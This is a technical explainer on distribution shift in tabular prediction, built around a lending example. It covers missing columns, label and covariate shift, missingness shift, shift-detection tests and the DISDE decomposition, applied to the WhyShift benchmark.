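A hidden confounder can also mislead an analyst who pools several sources. Reddy and colleagues simulated places in which the outcome rose with x everywhere, but a linear model trained on the pooled rows had a negative slope. This reversal, an instance of Simpson's paradox, arises when places with high values of x have low outcomes for other reasons. Adding summary statistics of x for each place recovered the right direction, and adding a proxy, a column that the hidden variable influenced, improved predictions further. In lending, the local unemployment rate could be a proxy. Reddy and colleagues show that proxies reduce conditional shift but increase covariate shift, as debt did.

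Their evidence that hidden confounding is common in real tables is weaker. In eight public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, they estimated how much information the place or group a row came from gave about each of four parts of the distribution, and all four differed in every dataset. Covariate shift with no hidden cause usually changes every part except P(y|x), so the argument depends on the estimates for P(y|x). Seven of these lie between 1.88 and 2.13, but nothing can give more than one bit of information about a yes-or-no outcome, so those seven cannot be correct measurements of that information.

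### Label shift on fewer columns

Label shift, unlike covariate shift, survives the loss of a column. If the distribution of s and u within each class is the same in both tables, adding up over u gives

q(s|y) = Σ_u q(s,u|y) = Σ_u p(s,u|y) = p(s|y)

The class weights q(y)/p(y) do not depend on the columns, so an analyst can estimate them from the shared columns and correct a model that uses only those. If the missing columns were the ones that separated defaulters from repayers, the confusion matrix on the remaining columns will be close to singular and the estimated class shares will be noisy. Label shift on the shared columns does not imply label shift on the full set of columns.

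*Augmented transfer regression learning for completely missing covariates* (2026) relaxes the label shift assumption for a target table that has outcomes but lacks some columns. In its example, the target is NHANES, a US health survey that lacks some measurements available in UK Biobank. The method assumes only that p(u|y,s), the distribution of the missing columns u given the outcome y and the shared columns s, is the same in both tables. The distribution of the shared columns within each class can therefore change.

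This assumption is weaker than label shift, but it does not cover the debt example, because the share of stable defaulters with high debt is 56% at A (0.05/0.09) and 88% at B (0.15/0.17). An analyst therefore has to decide whether the risk at each debt level or the distribution of debt within each group, defaulters and repayers, is more likely to stay fixed.

### When dropping a column helps

Leaving out a column can also remove a conditional shift. Suppose half of the stable applicants at each lender apply through a broker. A's brokers screen their clients, so 5% of broker applicants default, compared with 13% of direct applicants. B pays its brokers for every loan, and the two rates are reversed. With the broker column, A's model is wrong by eight points for every stable applicant at B. Without it, the model predicts 9% for all of them, which matches their average default rate but is four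 points off the rate for each group. The squared error falls from 0.0064 to 0.0016.

A column can be worth keeping even if its effect changes between datasets. Suppose the column splits a group into two equal halves, and the risk in the first half is higher than in the second by 2a at the source and 2b at the target, with the same average risk in both datasets. Keeping the column gives a squared error of (a − b)², and dropping it gives b². If a is positive, dropping the column is better only when b < a/2, meaning its effect has shrunk by more than half or reversed. If the broker effect only shrank from eight points to six, the model should keep the column.

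This may help explain why dropping columns that do not cause the outcome has worked poorly in practice. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 tabular datasets and found that those using all columns beat those using only causal ones on both source and target data. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison with XGBoost, average target accuracy was 69.9% with columns that clearly cause the outcome, 76.7% after adding those that arguably do, and 77.0% with all columns. For a plain neural network, adding the remaining columns reduced accuracy slightly, from 73.8% to 73.3%. Few of the dropped columns seem to have been as unstable as the broker column, and dropping the stable ones would have caused the same problem as missing debt.

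Blaas and colleagues simulated a case closer to the broker example. A patient characteristic was linked to the disease only through a third variable, and the link changed between populations. A model that used the characteristic could be less robust than one that ignored it. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst needs outcomes from the target or knowledge of why the column predicts the outcome.

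### Columns that share a name but not a meaning

Two tables can also have a column with the same name but different contents. If A records annual income and B records monthly income, A's model will treat nearly all of B's applicants as poor. Multiplying B's column by 12 fixes this, because each value in one table corresponds to exactly one in the other. Differences in coding are often harder to undo, such as when two lenders with identical applicants classify contractors differently.

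| Applicants | Share | Default rate | A's code | B's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 60% | 6% | Stable | Stable |
| Contractors | 10% | 27% | Stable | Unstable |
| Everyone else | 30% | 40% | Unstable | Unstable |

At A, 70% of applicants are "stable" and default at 9%. At B, 60% are "stable" and default at 6%, while the "unstable" group defaults at 36.8%, compared with 40% at A. Both P(x) and P(y|x) have changed, even though the two applicant populations are the same. A's model predicts an average default rate of 21.4% at B when the true rate is 18.3%, and weighting on the column gives the same wrong answer. The formula for missing columns applies here, with the real type of employment as u and the recorded code as s. If either lender has kept the finer categories, the analyst can recode its table to match the other. Otherwise, no rule based on this column can identify the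 contractors.

Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error among the causes of conditional shift. If A takes incomes from payslips and B asks applicants to estimate them, B's column is noisier, which makes income look like a weaker predictor. When the errors are random and their standard deviation is half that of true income, the best linear slope at B is 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 80% of the slope at A.

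### Missing values recorded as zeros

Recording practices also determine which values are missing. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a US healthcare provider whose records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for Covid-19 as vaccinated. According to public data, the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. The records were probably too low because many people had been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded share would rise suddenly without any change in patients' health.

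Zhou and colleagues define missingness shift as a change in which values are missing while the true inputs and outcomes keep the same joint distribution. Suppose A records every high debt, while B misses half of them at random and enters zero for both low and unrecorded debts. Both lenders have A's mix of stable applicants, so 10% of B's have a recorded high debt. The other 90% include the 80% with low debts and the 10% with unrecorded high debts. They default at (0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%)/0.9 = 7.2%, but A's model predicts 5%. This is not covariate shift, because P(y|x) has changed. It is not label shift either, because the overall default rate is still 9% and the share of defaulters with a recorded high debt has fallen from 56% to 28%.

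If B instead marked unrecorded debts as missing, whether they were high or low, the change would be covariate shift. Stable applicants with a missing debt would default at 9%, the average for stable applicants, and a model trained on data with such gaps could learn this. Zhou and colleagues prove that the change reduces to covariate shift when values go missing at random or depending only on columns that are always complete. *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for missingness that depends only on observed data. If applicants leave the question blank because their debts are high, a blank is a sign of risk, and it may indicate a different level of risk at a lender that requires an answer.

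Even when blanks are harmless, a model has to predict well for each pattern of blanks. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* builds on the observation that each pattern has its own best predictor, which stays the same across tables. Because a table with 20 columns has over a million possible patterns, the method learns the predictors jointly.

Average performance can hide failures on some patterns of missing values. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, by You, Ou and Shi, prediction sets meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time did so overall on hospital data, but only 82% of the time for patients with few missing values.

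When zeros hide the missing values, using A's model unchanged can be worse than predicting the average for everyone. Zhou and colleagues give an example that could describe losses on loans, with each column measured from its average. Suppose losses fall with income and rise with debt, and people with higher incomes also borrow more. If B's income column contains only zeros, A's model predicts the same loss for a high earner as for an average earner with the same debt. Suppose also that the coefficients are −3 for income and 1 for debt, debt rises by 3 for each unit of income, and all random terms have variance 1. The model's mean squared error at B is then 10, while predicting the average loss for everyone gives an error of 2.

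Zhou and colleagues also show how to correct the model without knowing how many values are missing from either table. When values go missing at random, the correction needs only the ratio between the tables' shares of nonzero entries. B records high debt for 10% of stable applicants and A for 20%, so an analyst can change half of A's high debts to zero at random and retrain. The model then predicts 7.2% for applicants with no recorded high debt, which is correct for B. The correction works only if both lenders' applicants have the same distribution of true debts. If high debt is really half as common at B and B's records are complete, the original prediction of 5% was right and the corrected one is wrong.

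## Detecting a shift and telling the three kinds apart

Importance weighting and the label-shift correction can give different estimates of the default rate from the same applications, so an analyst has to decide which shift has occurred before using either. Some tests need only B's applications, while others also need its loan outcomes.

### Comparing the inputs

The simplest tests compare one column at a time. If 30% of 1,000 applicants at A and 39.4% of 1,000 at B have unstable jobs, the difference is 4.4 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. For a numerical column such as income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of applicants below each income.

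The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of columns tested, reaching 64% for 20 unrelated columns each tested at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of columns, so each of the 20 columns counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.25%. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% but makes small shifts harder to detect.

Column tests also miss changes in how columns combine. Suppose half the applicants at each lender have stable jobs and half have high debt. At A, 80% of stable applicants have low debt and 80% of unstable applicants have high debt, while at B both figures are 20%. Each column has the same distribution in both tables, so testing the columns separately doesn't detect the shift.

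Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows. It uses a kernel to measure the similarity of two rows and calculates

MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

This is zero if the distributions are the same. In the job-status example, where similarity is 1 for two applicants with the same status and 0 otherwise, it is 0.5800 + 0.5225 − 2 × 0.5424 = 0.0177. To judge whether a value this large could arise by chance, the analyst shuffles the rows between the tables many times, recomputes the value after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original.

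A domain classifier can also serve as a test if the analyst checks whether its accuracy on held-out rows is better than chance. In the debt example, a classifier that can combine the two columns reaches 80% accuracy. If it uses only job status, with shares of 30% and 39.4% in the two datasets, the best possible accuracy is 54.7%, and it takes about 435 held-out rows for that to differ significantly from 50%.

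Another option is to compare the model's predictions on the two datasets instead of its inputs. A credit model, for example, gives each applicant one score, so there is only one column to test. Lipton and colleagues showed that under label shift, the shares of predicted classes change whenever the true class shares do, provided the confusion matrix is invertible. But this test misses any change in the inputs that leaves the distribution of predictions the same.

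*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these approaches on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The simulated shifts included added noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class. The table gives the share of shifts each approach detected.

| Method | 100 target images | 1,000 target images | 10,000 target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on each pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
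| Separate tests on the model's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on pixels | 28% | 55% | Not run |

The model's probabilities worked best even when the label-shift assumption was false. The domain classifier did badly with few images, probably because it needs some of them for training. These rankings may not carry over to tables. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the Bonferroni correction is much more severe than for a table with 20 columns.

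Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced three of the methods, with detection rates that differed by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. They then ran five tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They added an artificial label to the table, changed its relation to the columns partway through, and compared successive blocks of rows with a fixed reference sample.

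The column-by-column test flagged every block, including those before the change. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to identifier-like columns and to taking samples by position in the table instead of at random. For example, if customer numbers rise through a table, its first 10,000 rows and a later 20,000 rows will share no customer numbers. An analyst should therefore draw both samples at random and remove identifiers before testing, as they should before weighting.

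A fast approximation to MMD did much better. It flagged 80.4% of the changed blocks and 3.2% of the others when the researchers made a strong change to the label, but it was unreliable when they changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels. The other columns stayed the same throughout, so MMD could detect the change only because the researchers had included the label.

### What unlabelled rows cannot settle

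After a test shows that the inputs differ, the analyst still has to find out why. Suppose 39.4% of B's applicants have unstable jobs. If this is covariate shift, the default risk is still 9% for applicants with stable jobs and 40% for those with unstable jobs, so 21.2% of B's applicants will default. If it is label shift, B's overall default rate is 40%. The table shows 1,000 applicants at B in each case.

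| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Stable job, will repay | 551 | 468 |
| Stable job, will default | 55 | 138 |
| Unstable job, will repay | 236 | 132 |
| Unstable job, will default | 158 | 262 |
| All with stable jobs | 606 | 606 |
| All with unstable jobs | 394 | 394 |

B can observe only the last two rows, which are the same in both columns. Conditional shift could produce those two rows with any default rate. More applications would make the 39.4% more precise but wouldn't show which column is right.

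The accuracy of A's model is therefore unknown as well. The model predicts that everyone will repay, which is right for 78.8% of applicants under covariate shift and 60% under label shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. An analyst can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled target data only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(y|x) for the target. Assuming covariate shift meets this condition, as does assuming label shift, but assuming only that one of the two has occurred does not.

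Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, find a similar limit for prediction sets, which list every outcome the model considers plausible. Suppose the sets must contain the true outcome for at least 90% of defaulters and 90% of repayers. Without target labels or an assumption about the shift, guaranteeing this may require listing both outcomes for more applicants than would otherwise be necessary.

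Han and colleagues also give a method that sets the thresholds from target labels. To cover both classes at 90% with 95% confidence, it needs at least 42 labelled rows from each class before it can exclude anything. At a default rate of 21.2%, B would need about 200 finished loans to get 42 defaults.

### How extra columns can refute label shift

Label shift restricts what the target's inputs can look like. If defaulters and repayers each look the same as at A, B's applicants must be a mixture of A's two groups:

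q(x) = π p(x|default) + (1 − π) p(x|repayment)

where π is B's default rate. Job status alone fits such a mixture when 39.4% of B's applicants have unstable jobs, but a second column can contradict it. Suppose 50% of A's defaulters and 10% of its repayers had missed a payment in the year before they applied. If B's default rate is 40%, as job status implies, then 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% of its applicants should have missed one. If only 15% have, this column implies a default rate of 12.5%. With 1,000 rows in each table, sampling error is very unlikely to explain the disagreement, so the analyst can reject label shift without a single outcome from B.

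More columns allow more checks. Two yes-or-no columns have four combinations, and because their shares must add up to one, only three of the shares are free to vary. Choosing π can make the mixture match one of these three, but it may still not match the other two.

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn this into a formal test on a single score, such as the model's estimated risk. They find the mixture of A's two score distributions that is closest to B's and measure the remaining distance. They then simulate tables in which the mixture is correct to see how often chance alone produces a distance at least that large.

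Passing this test does not prove label shift. Vaz and colleagues give an example in which the scores of both target classes are distributed like those of one source class. If B's defaulters and repayers both looked like A's defaulters, the mixture with π = 100% would fit perfectly, even though B's repayers no longer resembled A's. Covariate shift can also produce inputs that happen to fit a mixture, as in the job-status example.

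Unlabelled rows can refute label shift, but there is no equivalent check for covariate shift. Whatever mix of applicants B has, they could have the same risks as similar applicants at A, provided that A has lent to such people. At most, unlabelled rows can show that some target inputs lie outside the source's support, where the covariate shift assumption cannot be used.

Weaker assumptions can also be enough to identify the target distribution. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that the joint distribution of the outcome and a few columns changes, while the distribution of the other columns given these stays the same. It proves that unlabelled target rows then determine the full target distribution, even if the analyst does not know which columns changed. The proof requires the other columns' distributions to differ enough between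 classes to be linearly independent.

### Tests that use target outcomes

The outcomes of 100 finished loans from B are enough to distinguish the two explanations of the 39.4%. With that many loans, the standard error of B's default rate is between four and five percentage points, so a true rate of 21.2% is easy to tell from 40%. An observed rate of 31% would count against both explanations and suggest conditional shift.

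However, the loans must be a fair sample. A borrower can default in the second month, but a repaid loan usually runs to the end of its term, so the first loans to finish will include too many defaults. The analyst should instead take all loans from an early period and wait until each has had time to finish.

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, test each part of the distribution separately. They measure differences by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the target, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It splits in two ways, like the joint distribution itself:

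KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

The table gives these quantities, in thousandths, for the two explanations above and for the original conditional-shift version of B, which has A's mix of applicants but risks of 25% and 44%.

| Lender B | KL(x) | KL(y given x) | KL(y) | KL(x given y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 20.0 | 0 | 2.7 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Label shift | 20.2 | 107.4 | 127.6 | 0 | 127.6 |
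| Conditional shift | 0 | 78.3 | 44.8 | 33.5 | 78.3 |

Covariate shift has a zero in the column for y given x, and label shift has a zero in the column for x given y. Maia Polo and colleagues use domain classifiers to estimate the total shift and the parts for x and for y, then subtract each part from the total to get the conditional parts.

Sampling error makes the estimates nonzero even when there is no shift, so each needs a significance test. To test for a shift in P(x|y), the analyst shuffles rows between the tables within each outcome class, so that defaulters are swapped only with defaulters. If each class has the same feature distribution at both lenders, shuffling does not systematically change the estimate. The false-alarm rate is at most the chosen significance level when the outcome has a limited number of classes.

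The same approach fails for P(y|x) when the inputs are detailed, because few applicants have identical inputs. Maia Polo and colleagues instead fit a model of the outcome to the labelled training rows from both tables. They then replace the target outcomes with random draws from that model and check whether the real outcomes give a larger divergence than the draws do.

This test has a weaker guarantee. Its false-alarm rate can exceed the chosen level by up to the distance between the fitted and true joint distributions of the test outcomes, and this distance grows with the number of test rows. If the model estimates the risk of stable applicants at 11% when the true risk is 9%, and the test set contains 1,000 of them, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 75% for a chosen level of 5%. The actual rate may be much lower, but a rejection is convincing only if the outcome model is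 well calibrated.

The framework's main real example is Brazilian credit data from August 2019 to May 2020. Maia Polo and colleagues used 20,000 people per month and five columns to predict whether each person would fall 30 days behind on a debt in the next three months. The shifts in P(x) and P(x|y) grew from the start. From February 2020, when the three-month outcome period included the first months of the pandemic, changes in P(y) and P(y|x) made up more of the total shift. The researchers suggest longer payment intervals and lower interest rates as causes, but the test cannot identify the cause.

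### Two domain classifiers

A simpler method, published in August 2026, measures the change in the inputs and the change in P(y|x) on a common scale. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, pools equal numbers of rows from the two tables and writes Z for the table each row came from. Mutual information, I, measures how much one variable reveals about another. By its chain rule,

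I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

The first term on the right measures how well the inputs reveal a row's origin. The second measures what the outcome adds once the inputs are known, and it is zero if P(y|x) is the same in both tables. Estimating them takes three steps:

1. Train one domain classifier on x and another on x and y.
2. Calculate each classifier's cross-entropy (CE), its average log-loss, on held-out rows. Guessing 50% for every row gives ln 2, or 0.693.
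3. Estimate I(Z; X) as ln 2 − CE(Z|X), and I(Z; Y|X) as CE(Z|X) − CE(Z|X, Y).

In the label-shift version with a 40% default rate, the best possible cross-entropies are 0.6882 and 0.6641. The input score is therefore 0.005 and the conditional score is 0.024. In the covariate-shift version with the same applicants, the input score is again 0.005 but the conditional score is zero.

A positive conditional score rules out covariate shift, but it doesn't distinguish label shift from other changes in P(y|x). With a third classifier, trained on y alone, I(Z; X, Y) could instead be split into I(Z; Y) + I(Z; X|Y), where the second term is zero under label shift.

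Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets from synthetic data and two public tables, Electricity and Covertype. Each measure's separation score is its ROC-AUC for distinguishing pairs with a changed feature-label relation from pairs with only covariate shift.

| Measure | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Two domain classifiers | 1.00 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity | 1.00 |
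| Classifier test with local shuffling | 0.90 |
| Five measures that apply models across tables | 0.78–0.82 |
| MMD and sliced Wasserstein distance on inputs | 0.00 |

The two measures in the last row score zero, worse than random guessing, because they respond only to the inputs and so gave every pair with covariate shift a higher value than every pair with a changed relation. Measures that apply one table's model to the other may require the model to extrapolate. In one simulation with a fixed relation, such a measure rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two tables' inputs moved apart, while the conditional score stayed within 0.002 of zero.

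Most of these shifts were artificial. In the two public tables, Oda created covariate shift by sampling rows unevenly and changed the relation between inputs and labels by reassigning the classes in one region. Reassigning every label in a region is much easier to detect than a rise in default risk from 9% to 17%. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the method measures the right quantity, but weaker evidence of how well it would work on two lenders. Oda also applied the method to INSECTS, a dataset with documented changes, and found both input and conditional shifts. This is a weaker check, because knowing when a change happened does not establish how much of it was of each kind.

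The nearest-neighbour estimate matched the classifiers on these tables but failed when Oda added many uninformative columns. With 64 columns, only two of them informative, its separation score was 0.72. Random-forest domain classifiers still scored 1.00 with 128 columns, and gradient boosting with 256.

The method's main limitation is that it needs the two tables' inputs to overlap. The two scores cannot add up to more than ln 2, so the conditional score must be small when the inputs nearly determine which table a row came from. Suppose only 5% of each lender's applicants have inputs that also occur at the other lender, and those inputs are equally common at both. The conditional score is then at most 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ 0.035, even if every outcome in the shared region is reversed. A low conditional score is therefore inconclusive when overlap is small, and Oda recommends deferring the decision.

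No statistical test can determine how P(y|x) differs between two tables at inputs that occur in only one of them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of conditional shift is not well defined when supports differ, and proposes a replacement that can be estimated from finite samples. Cai and colleagues restrict the comparison to a shared distribution proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both tables.

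A poor first classifier can also inflate the conditional score. The estimated score equals the true one plus the first classifier's excess loss minus the second's. If the first misses a pattern in x that y reveals, y seems to add information when it does not. Oda built an example in which only the spread of the inputs changed. The true conditional score was zero, but linear classifiers gave 0.024, as large as the real score in the label-shift example. Gradient boosting removed the false signal, so an analyst should try several types of classifier before concluding that the relation between x and y has changed.

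### Harmful and harmless shifts

With enough rows, a test will detect differences that are too small to matter. If 30% of 100,000 applicants at A and 31% of 100,000 at B have unstable jobs, the difference is almost five standard errors. But under covariate shift, this difference raises the default rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test images in MNIST, partly because the handwritten sixes slant differently, but judged it harmless after checking the model's accuracy. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *When to Trust a PFN* that tests on inputs alone can raise alarms about harmless shifts, so their monitor for tabular foundation models looks for signs that predictions are failing instead.

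The opposite mistake is more dangerous. When B has A's mix of applicants but a conditional shift, accuracy falls from 81.7% to 69.3%, and no test on the inputs can detect it. Methods that estimate accuracy without target labels have the same weakness. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source predictions above it equals the model's source accuracy, then use the share of target predictions above it to estimate target accuracy. On image and text data, their estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But if the inputs have the same distribution in the source and target, the method returns the source accuracy even if the outcomes have changed.

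A few target labels can show whether a detected shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the rows that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target and measuring the model's accuracy on them. This finds problems quickly, but that accuracy should be compared with the model's accuracy on similar rows from the source. When 39.4% of B's applicants have unstable jobs, the classifier would pick out that group. Under covariate shift, A's model is correct for 60% of them, well below its average of 81.7% at A, but it was also correct for only 60% of such applicants at A. Since the model is no worse for this group at B, replacing it might not help.

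To estimate overall accuracy, B needs a random sample of outcomes. About 250 are enough for a margin of five percentage points either way if accuracy is near 80%. If B's decisions depend on the estimated probabilities, it should check their calibration as well.

### Choosing a test

The table assumes that the analyst already has labelled rows from the source.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss | Target data needed |
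|---|---|---|---|
| Column-by-column tests | Changes in single columns | Changes in how columns combine, or in P(y given x) alone | Unlabelled rows |
| MMD or domain classifier on x | Changes in P(x), including combinations of columns | Changes in P(y given x) alone | Unlabelled rows |
| Test on model outputs | Changes in the distribution of predictions | Input changes that leave the predictions' distribution the same, or changes in P(y given x) alone | Unlabelled rows |
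| Mixture test | Inputs that label shift cannot produce | Other shifts whose inputs still fit a mixture | Unlabelled rows |
| Test of equal P(x given y) | Departures from label shift | Changes in class shares alone | Labelled rows from each class |
| Test of equal P(y given x) | Departures from covariate shift | Changes where the inputs do not overlap | Labelled rows and a good outcome model |
| Two domain classifiers | The sizes of the changes in P(x) and P(y given x) | Changes in P(y given x) where the inputs barely overlap | Labelled rows |
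| Accuracy on a random sample | Harm to the model's accuracy | The kind of shift, or harm to its probabilities | Labelled rows |

Every result applies only to the columns tested, which both datasets must have. Adding a column can reverse a result that was correct for job status alone. In the earlier examples, adding the missing debt column removes a conditional shift, and adding the broker column reveals one.

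## How much each kind of shift costs in real tables

A test can detect changes in both P(x) and P(y|x) without showing which change made the model worse. Suppose 70% of applicants at lender A have stable jobs, compared with 30% at lender B. Applicants with stable jobs default at a rate of 9% at A and 17% at B, while those with unstable jobs default at a rate of 40% at both. A's model predicts that everyone will repay, so its error rate equals the default rate, which is 0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 40% = 18.3% at A and 0.3 × 17% + 0.7 × 40% = 33.1% at B. The error rate rises by 14.8 percentage points, partly because more of B's applicants have unstable jobs and partly because its applicants with stable jobs default more often.

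### Splitting the increase into three parts

Cai and colleagues developed distribution shift decomposition (DISDE) to measure each contribution. The method needs labelled rows from both tables, but it works even when there are too few target rows to train a new model. R_P(x) is the model's average loss on source rows with inputs x, and R_Q(x) is its average loss on target rows with the same inputs. An analyst can compare the two only where both tables have rows, so DISDE compares them on a shared distribution S, which is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). For job status, this expression equals 0.7 × 0.3/(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.21 for stable applicants and 0.3 × 0.7/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.21 for unstable ones, so S gives the two groups equal weight.

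The increase in loss is then the sum of three parts:

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P])

+ E_S[R_Q − R_P]

+ (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first and third parts change the inputs and keep P(y|x) fixed, while the second does the reverse.

| Applicants | Default risks | Error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | 18.3% | |
| Shared | A's | 24.5% | 6.2 |
| Shared | B's | 28.5% | 4.0 |
| B's | B's | 33.1% | 4.6 |

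The inputs account for 6.2 + 4.6 = 10.8 points and the change in P(y|x) for 4.0.

No table contains a sample from S, so the analyst reweights the rows of both tables to imitate one. If the tables are the same size, the weight on a source row is the domain classifier's probability π(x) that the row came from the target, and the weight on a target row is 1 − π(x). Rows that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct table get little weight. If the target supplies a share α of the pooled rows, the analyst divides both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)). With 9,000 rows from A and 1,000 from B, π is 0.045 for stable applicants and 0.206 for unstable ones, so their rows in A get weights of 0.33 and 0.78. The two groups in A then have about the same total weight, because 0.7 × 0.33 ≈ 0.3 × 0.78.

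These weights cannot exceed 1/(1 − α) for source rows or 1/α for target rows, whereas the importance weight q(x)/p(x) has no upper limit. The effective sample from A is 84% of its rows, compared with 57% when A's loans are used to represent B's applicants. B's smaller sample causes most of the uncertainty. With 250 finished loans from B, the standard error of the P(y|x) part is about 2.9 points, so an estimate of 4.0 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 loans, the standard error is about 1.4 points.

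Cai and colleagues suggest a different response to each part. If the first is large, reweighting the source rows may be enough. If the second is large, they suggest collecting target labels or adding a missing column. If the third is large, they suggest collecting labels for the kinds of applicant that are rare in the source. They also warn that the division between the two input parts is somewhat arbitrary.

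### What the parts depend on

The 8-point rise in risk affects only stable applicants, so its contribution depends on their share of the mix used for the comparison. It contributes 5.6 points with A's mix, 4.0 with the shared mix and 2.4 with B's. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the target's mix, which would assign 12.4 points to the inputs and 2.4 to the relation between inputs and outcome. This decomposition has only two parts, but it requires source rows wherever the target has them. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions changed little with other definitions of the shared distribution.

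Changes in P(y|x) can also cancel out. If the risk had fallen from 40% to 32% for unstable applicants and risen from 9% to 17% for stable ones, the second part would be zero even though everyone's risk had changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* therefore looks for subgroups where performance fell sharply, and then for the columns that explain the fall.

The second part also leaves out any change in P(y|x) where the tables don't overlap. If A refused everyone with an income below 20,000 and B lends to them, the third part includes all the extra errors on these borrowers, whether they are riskier than A's borrowers because they are poor or because B treats them differently. When the tables overlap little, DISDE can therefore attribute a conditional shift to the inputs.

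Even when one part of the loss is large, retraining may not recover it. B's true default risks of 17% and 40% are both below one half, so even a model trained on a million of B's loans would predict repayment for everyone and make just as many errors. To reduce them, B would need to add a column that separates defaulters from repayers better than job status does.

The analyst can replace x with any other summary of a row. Cai and colleagues used the internal features of a neural network to study a satellite image classifier trained to give source and target images similar features. The classifier did no better on the target than an ordinary network. Using DISDE, they found that it lost less accuracy than the ordinary network from changes in the features' distribution but more from changes in the relation between features and labels.

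### Known shifts in census data

Cai and colleagues checked the decomposition on their three employment models, where they had created the shifts themselves. For the West Virginia model without the education column, it correctly attributed much of the lost accuracy in Maryland to a change in P(y|x). For the model trained only on people aged 25 or under, most of the loss was in the third part, which reflects inputs that are rare or absent in the source. When young people were merely overrepresented, the first part was larger. The domain classifier also relied most on age, the column that had changed.

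The three remedies that worked (the education column, data on older people and reweighting) match these results. But one kind of shift dominated in each case, and the researchers knew which. The experiments don't show how accurately the method divides a loss between two kinds of shift when both are large.

The *Week 2* (2025) lecture slides on the course website of Hongseok Namkoong, who helped develop DISDE, list two further limitations. The shared distribution is hard to interpret with many columns, and separating changes in P(x) from changes in P(y|x) is only "a bare minimum" for choosing a remedy.

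### Conditional shift between places

Liu and colleagues used DISDE to build WhyShift, a benchmark that records which kind of shift each pair of tables contains. The 2023 version has five datasets. Three come from the US census and cover income, change of address and public health insurance. The other two cover the length of taxi rides and the severity of road accidents. In most settings, the source is one state or city and the targets are other states or cities.

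The table covers seven pairs, with the best XGBoost model for each. It converts the published percentage shares into points of accuracy.

| Task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy | Due to P(y given x) | Due to inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| Address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Taxi rides | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 16.1 | 0 |
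| Public insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Road accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| Public insurance | New York in 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Income | Mostly younger, mostly older people | 11.2 | 0 | 11.2 |

Liu and colleagues chose these pairs to represent a wide range of shifts, so the pairs show how large the losses can be but not how often each kind of shift occurs. They created the last pair artificially by sampling Californians unevenly by age, because natural covariate shifts were scarce in their data.

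The 2023 paper gives inconsistent figures for a larger set of 169 pairs, attributing the loss mainly to a shift in P(y|x) in 80% of them in one place and 87.2% in another. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a retitled version of the study, again found conditional shift to be the most common kind. The November 2024 revision compares 60,000 combinations of method and settings on five datasets.

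The documentation for the *WhyShift* software gives a more detailed count for the five datasets of the 2023 version, listing the pairs in which accuracy fell by more than five points and whether a change in P(y|x) or in the inputs caused more than half of the fall.

| Task | Source and target differ in | Pairs with a fall above five points | Mostly due to P(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | State | 69 | 67 |
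| Address | State | 99 | 84 |
| Public insurance | State | 115 | 104 |
| Taxi rides | City | 5 | 4 |
| Road accidents | State | 25 | 12 |
| Public insurance | Year | 4 | 0 |

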